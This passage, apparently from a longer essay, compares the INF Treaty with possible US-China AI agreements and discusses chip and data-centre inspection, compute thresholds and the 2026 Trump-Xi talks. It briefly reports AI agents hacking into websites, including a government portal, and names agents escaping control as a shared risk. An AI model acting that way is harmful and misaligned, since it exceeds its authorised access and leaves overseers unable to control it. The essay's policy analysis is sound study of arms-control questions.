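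Letting a machine decide to fire nuclear weapons is the most replaceable use of AI. Officers and political leaders already make this decision, so a government loses little by keeping them in charge, and it gains some assurance that a software error abroad will not start a war. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. But there is no public evidence that either country had given a machine this power. The pledge is closer to the treaties that kept nuclear weapons out of orbit and off the seabed than to the INF Treaty, because nobody had to scrap anything.

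AI that speeds up battlefield decisions is a better match for the Pershing II. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese army wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its adversaries. Human staff officers can do the same work more slowly, so the reason to buy the system is its speed. That speed also alarms the other side, which has less time to react. As with the Pershing II, V and H rise together, so the other side's fear alone does not show that both countries would want a ban.

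Automated hacking is frightening in a rival's hands, and human hackers can do part of the job. But a model that finds weaknesses in a power company's network can also help the company repair them, whereas a Pershing II could not shoot down an SS-20. A country that gave up automated hacking would therefore lose some of its defence too. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, made a version of this argument in November 2026, saying that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

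The most capable general models are the least like INF missiles, because nothing else can do what they do. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that month that AI was "the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A government that believes this will value its frontier models the way Moscow valued its long-range ballistic missiles, which it was never likely to abolish.

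But a rule can take away much less than the whole technology. If developers had to test a new model for certain dangers before releasing it, V would be only what they lost through the delay. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin in November 2026, proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before release. The INF Treaty offered no partial restriction of this kind, since Washington and Moscow either kept a missile or destroyed it.

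AI may also harm the country that builds it, which adds a term to the earlier inequality. Let a be the damage a government expects from accidents with its own systems. A mutual ban then attracts it if

H > V − a.

With the invented values used earlier for the 2000s, V = 7 and H = 5, a ban is not worthwhile. If a is 3, V − a falls to 4 and the ban becomes worthwhile, although nothing about the rival has changed. If a is larger than V, the government should stop even if its rival continues.

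Soviet generals had a similar experience when their own studies found that most troops on a nuclear battlefield would die of radiation. There is now a small piece of evidence of the same kind about AI. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged in 2026 that its agents, programs that carry out tasks online on their own, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists agents that escape control among the dangers both countries share. But the two governments may put very different numbers on *a*. Trump calls the technology "almost completely good", and someone who thinks so will set *a* close to zero.

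### Something to count

Inspectors could count SS-20s because each weighed 42.7 tonnes in its canister and had a declared base. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy onto a drive. A government could delete a model in front of foreign inspectors, but it could not prove that it had kept no copy.

The negotiators of 1987 had a milder version of this problem with nuclear warheads, which are small and secret in design. The treaty did not require the warheads to be destroyed, only the missiles and launchers, which were big enough to find. For AI, the equivalents are the chips and the data centres that house them. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, because developers adjust its weights by passing huge amounts of data through it. Two studies led by Mauricio Baker start from this fact. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification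 and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) looks for lessons in the history of nuclear inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) works out how inspection might operate. It covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so that small firms and universities could carry on undisturbed.

However, building a frontier model takes thousands of chips, while running a finished copy takes far fewer. Limits on chips can help governments supervise the building of a model, but they do little once somebody has published or stolen it. In July 2026 Xi urged other countries to adopt open-source AI, meaning models that anybody can download. The United States could not recall a published model the way it brought its cruise missiles home from Europe in 1991.

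AI chips also differ from the SS-20 in having mostly civilian uses. The treaty banned the missile outright, so finding one was enough to prove a violation. A country is not going to ban AI chips, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were being used for. The nearest parallel is the factory at Votkinsk, where one production line could have made both a legal missile and a banned one. Inspectors there could tell the two apart by a 20-centimetre difference in one stage, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a weather model or a hacking tool.

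A treaty would therefore need a threshold, such as a quantity of computing above which a training run came under inspection. This would play the part of the 500-kilometre line in the INF Treaty, but better methods keep lowering the amount of computing needed for a given ability. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 20,000 chips today and that the requirement halves every year. After three years it takes

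20,000 ÷ 2³ = 2,500 chips.

A rule that applied only above 10,000 chips would cover today's run but miss the later one. Baker says negotiators would ideally lower the threshold as methods improve. The two governments would therefore have to keep renegotiating the most important number in the treaty, and each would know roughly which of its own projects a new threshold would cover.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, borrow three further contrasts from an article by Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons are physical and need large industrial sites, while AI is digital. And AI changes too quickly for slow negotiations. Frontier training also needs large industrial sites, which weakens the second contrast.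 The third is serious, because the INF talks took six years from their opening to the signing ceremony. The missiles under negotiation at the end were still the ones that had worried Schmidt and Brezhnev, but a particular AI model would be obsolete after six years of talks.

### What inspectors could check

Baker reviewed the inspection systems for nuclear agreements on the spread of weapons, Soviet-American arms limits and nuclear tests. He finds that the strongest system in each of these three groups has had no known major failure, and he counts the INF Treaty's among them. This is rather generous to the treaty, since its inspectors found neither the undeclared SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe nor the 9M729, which Russia developed after inspections had ended.

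There may be more to learn from the weaker systems. For years, the international inspectors who checked that civilian nuclear material was not going into bombs concentrated on the sites that governments had declared, and they repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments gave the inspectors much stronger powers.

Baker and colleagues build their proposals around the same distinction. Inspectors would have to confirm that a country was using its declared chips as it claimed and that it had no undeclared ones. The 2025 study describes six layers of checks that could do this, three technical and three relying on people. Most have some counterpart in the INF Treaty.

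| INF method | Possible AI counterpart | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data exchange | declarations of data centres, chips and large training runs | agreed definitions of what to declare |
| Counting missiles at bases | counting chips in data centres | a way to show that nobody has altered the chips |
| Portal monitoring | devices that intercept data passing between chips | suitable devices, and software to interpret the data |
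| Neutron detector | power meters, and repeat runs of sampled work | tests that catch faked records; computers both sides trust |
| Short-notice visits | visits to data centres, interviews with staff | the right to enter; protection for those who talk |
| Satellites and spies | the same, with whistleblowers | evidence of how much they would find |

To see how the technical checks might work, suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and operates for 90 days. It can do 900,000 chip-days of work, and its operator must account for all of it. Inspectors estimate the total from the electricity the chips draw. If their estimate is accurate only to within 5 per cent, the operator could hide

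0.05 × 900,000 = 45,000 chip-days,

or as much work as 500 chips can do in 90 days. That is too little to train a frontier model. A hundred such sites could hide the work of 50,000 chips between them, although the operator would then have to link chips in many places into a single run. The neutron detector at SS-25 bases had an easier job, since it only had to tell one warhead from three.

Inspectors could also have some of the declared work repeated. If the operator had falsified 5 per cent of a training run and inspectors repeated 60 pieces chosen at random, their chance of hitting at least one false piece would be

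1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The eight random canister openings a year at Votkinsk relied on the same principle. Repeating a computation is more complicated than opening a canister, though, because the same program can give slightly different results when run twice, and a clever cheat could prepare false code and data that pass the test. Baker and colleagues list both among the problems engineers still have to solve.

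Secrecy is a bigger obstacle here than it was for missiles. A Soviet officer could measure a Pershing II without being able to take it home, but an inspector who can read a model's weights can steal the whole model. This is an extreme form of Coe and Vaynman's transparency trade-off. The proposed answer is to have equipment that both sides have examined check a declaration and report only whether it is true. Checks built into the chips give inspectors the most information, but China would have to trust American designers and the United States would have to trust Chinese ones. Devices attached outside the chips partly avoid this problem, and engineers could fit some of them to existing machines.

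Neither kind is ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress, and they call for pilot programmes and for experts paid to defeat the designs. Whistleblower schemes, interviews and intelligence work need much less preparation, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. An engineer in a secret Chinese government project would take a far greater risk by reporting a violation than one at a private American firm.

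Even a perfect inspection would only show that a developer had followed the rule. If the rule required a test of whether a model could help terrorists build a biological weapon, inspectors could confirm that the developer had run the test and reported the score honestly, but someone would still have to show that the score measured the danger. By contrast, a missile that could fly 5,000 kilometres was plainly an INF missile. Fujimoto and Benz make this point with the neutron detector, which gave a physical reading that any trained expert could confirm. They find no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens, and they judge that methods for reading a model's internal workings are too immature to settle an argument between experts.

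AI weapons are harder to inspect than data centres. A data centre needs a great deal of electricity and equipment, whereas a drone that needs its operator's permission to attack may differ from one that does not by a few lines of code, which an army can change overnight. Limits on AI weapons may therefore be easy to promise but almost impossible to check. Limits on frontier development are easier to check in principle, but countries would have to give up far more. By Scharre and Lamberth's two criteria, limits on AI weapons may thus be more desirable to states than limits on frontier development, but less feasible.

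Baker is nonetheless fairly optimistic about inspecting chips. He argues that, with the right preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those governments managed in the nuclear case. The two superpowers told each other where their missile bases were, so disclosing data centres should not be unthinkable. He roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections could be similar to that of existing nuclear inspections, or lower. He concedes that when he wrote in 2023, governments were probably less willing to accept burdensome checks for AI, because they gave its dangers a fairly low priority. He also leaves aside whether the two countries would want the same rules.

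### Whether two states are enough

The United States and the Soviet Union could abolish INF missiles because they owned most of the missiles that worried each other. The arrangement lasted until other countries, above all China, had built enough of their own. Kissinger and Allison described China as the only AI superpower besides the United States, which suggests that a two-country agreement on frontier AI might be enough at first. Baker notes in a footnote that this would require countries outside the agreement to be cautious themselves, too far behind to matter, or deterred or blocked by its members.

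How long a two-country agreement stays useful depends on what it restricts. If Washington and Beijing froze the abilities of their best models while a third country 18 months behind kept working, that country would catch up within 18 months, or sooner if it could copy published models. The two would then have to bring it into the agreement or drop the freeze. An agreement to test models before release would last longer, because it would slow its members much less. The ban on INF missiles stayed useful for about two decades partly because a missile programme takes many years.

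Taiwan and the countries that host data centres would also have to cooperate from the start. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so an AI version of portal monitoring would probably have to count chips at factory gates in Taiwan. Chinese companies also rent computing power in data centres in other countries. Under the INF Treaty, West Germany, Italy and the other host countries admitted Soviet inspectors, but Moscow and Washington both recognised those governments, whereas Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory.

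In 1987 American defence firms objected to letting Soviet inspectors demand entry to their plants, and only Hercules ended up with inspectors at its gate. An agreement on frontier AI would subject every large developer to inspection. Washington can require its companies by law to admit inspectors, but that would take a political effort that the INF Treaty mostly avoided.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

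Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Economic officials are therefore handling AI on both sides, whereas foreign ministries and generals handled the INF missiles.

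At a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to continue the dialogue. The White House said the next session would take place by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese statement called it AI.

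The incident channel could help the American and Chinese governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive systems in either country, as OpenAI's had got into websites elsewhere. Neither government could easily convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. But the channel's value depends on its details. The superpowers' risk reduction centres used more than three dozen standard messages, each tied to an event that the INF Treaty defined. The investor Stephen Wu pointed out that the new agreement might not specify whether a stolen model counts as an incident, or who would answer the call.

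*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss"), a 玉渊谭天 commentary republished on a Chinese financial site, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators. It says the two sides should use the next session to agree on what counts as a major risk, settle which incidents each must report and how quickly, and give more countries a voice. It also calls for consequences for a government that fails to report. Bessent described a less demanding agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his hope that the talks would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

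Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI must not launch major operations on its own. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting included these commitments. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese account named no limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has said which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. An officer might satisfy the rule by approving a whole campaign once, without approving each strike.

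The two governments scheduled the next AI session for 27 November. Trump and Xi also planned to meet in Miami in mid-December, with AI regulation reportedly on the agenda, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investors' site.

Trump has ruled out binding limits. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, though he said it had some bad elements that needed careful management. After the September summit he had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

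Some people inside the industry disagree with that course. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humans would struggle to keep control of systems a thousand times smarter than themselves. He wanted researchers to leave the "default path" but did not demand a halt. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Trump can keep talking to Xi without accepting any of this, but a treaty that slowed American companies would need his signature.

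### Neither 1983 nor 1987

| | Late 1983 | Spring 1987 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Reagan had met no Soviet leader | two summits | three summits since May |
| Talks | Soviet delegation walks out | moving quickly | under way, with no limits on the table |
| Concessions | both sides far apart | large Soviet ones | none that costs either side much |
| Inspection | hardly discussed | Moscow offers more than Washington wants | not on the public agenda |
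| Other relations | missiles arriving on both sides | Sakharov free, war in Afghanistan | trade truce, tighter American chip controls |

The tone between Trump and Xi is far warmer than the tone between Washington and Moscow was in 1983. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes hand-holding and a brief hug, and Trump told Xi that with the two of them in charge "we are never going to have a problem". Reagan and Gorbachev were never this friendly while they made the main INF bargains, and in private Gorbachev called Reagan a caveman.

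In substance, the present looks more like 1983, because each side has a reason to wait. In the early 1980s Soviet leaders hoped that Western protesters would stop the American missiles without Moscow giving anything up. Today each government may hope to pull so far ahead in AI that it needs no agreement. By the calculation used earlier for Moscow, with the same invented values, a government does better to wait if it puts its chance of getting that far ahead above 40 per cent. If Washington and Beijing each put their chance at 60 per cent, neither will agree to a deal, and at least one must be too optimistic, since they cannot both win. Bessent said in November that China's own chips were probably many years behind. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, thinks that Beijing wants to "keep dragging things out and keep talking", according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp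 of third summit*.

NATO ended Moscow's wait by deploying missiles that the Soviet Union wanted removed. The closest American equivalent is control over advanced chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how a buyer used its chips, Washington could replace broad export bans with narrower rules and let American companies sell more. Offering chips in return for inspection would give both sides something. But in the week of the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened the controls again, including on chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. The offer may also be losing value, since Bessent says that China has ordered few of the chips it is still allowed to buy while it tries to build its own. The American missiles in Europe, by contrast, still worried Moscow when it signed the treaty.

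A real thaw between the two countries would show in policies outside the AI talks. The trade truce could become permanent before parts of it expire on 10 January 2027. Beijing could free two Americans whom Washington considers wrongfully detained, as Gorbachev freed Sakharov, and the two armies could agree on rules for encounters near Taiwan. None of this had happened by the Shenzhen summit. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) call the détente fragile. Washington eventually believed Gorbachev's changes because they hurt him politically at home, and neither Trump nor Xi has yet accepted comparable political harm for better relations.

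### Whether an agreement has to wait

Several arguments imply that limits on AI must wait until relations improve, though few people say so outright. Trachtenberg's case against arms control applies directly, since he thinks American and Chinese aims are incompatible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Besides bad relations, he points to Trump's belief that the United States is ahead, which he thinks makes Trump feel free to approve talks but gives him little reason to accept limits. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, notes that farm trade is easier to settle than AI or chips, and that early results on farm trade could build trust. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the time for AI arms control "may not be now" because governments are still working out what they want from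 military AI.

The opposing view is that danger can bring rivals together before they are friends. Baker and colleagues cite the aftermath of the Cuban missile crisis and of the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, when governments cooperated quickly, and imagine that a terrorist attack carried out with AI could have the same effect. Former officials quoted by Chow argue from self-interest that safety talks would teach Washington about China's advances and weaknesses. Egel and Vaynman's general argument also supports this view, because it requires each side to gain from a deal but not to trust the other. In November, Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, listed cooperation on AI among the things that would steady relations with the United States, while objecting to the overuse of security arguments, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026).

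The historical examples support the second view only up to a point. The measures that followed the 2001 attacks were mostly aimed at terrorists, so the great powers gave up little of their own strength. The missile crisis did lead to limits on the superpowers' own weapons, but the test ban of 1963 avoided the question of inspections. Judging by these examples, a frightening AI accident could well lead to a quick agreement, probably on something that each country could already check from outside the other's borders.

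For AI weapons, a narrow agreement without inspectors may be the best available. An unwritten promise to keep humans involved commits nobody to much. Writing it down and defining a major operation would at least give commanders a rule to train by. Liao warns that without clear limits, officers under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also says experts have worked out too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war, and wants them to do that work first. Fujimoto and Benz recommend confidence-building measures, which are exchanges of information that reduce suspicion without limiting any weapon.

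Frontier AI development offers a better chance to follow the path from Stockholm through the INF Treaty to START I, in which inspectors reached the most important weapons last. Baker draws on the later part of this sequence in proposing a limited inspection system for AI that governments could expand if they decided they wanted stronger rules. For instance, Washington and Beijing might each let the other's experts test a power meter and a repeat run at one civilian data centre, without limiting anyone's models.

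Downs and his colleagues would object that such an exercise proves little, because both countries would keep a rule that required almost nothing of them. A sceptic could add that the seabed treaty of 1971 also looked like a first step, yet seventeen years passed before Soviet and American inspectors visited each other's missile bases. By then a Soviet leader had changed his mind, and no pilot project could have caused that. But engineers can build the equipment such a leader would need before he appears. In late 1983, at about the time the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks, the Pentagon asked Sandia for ways to monitor a factory gate.
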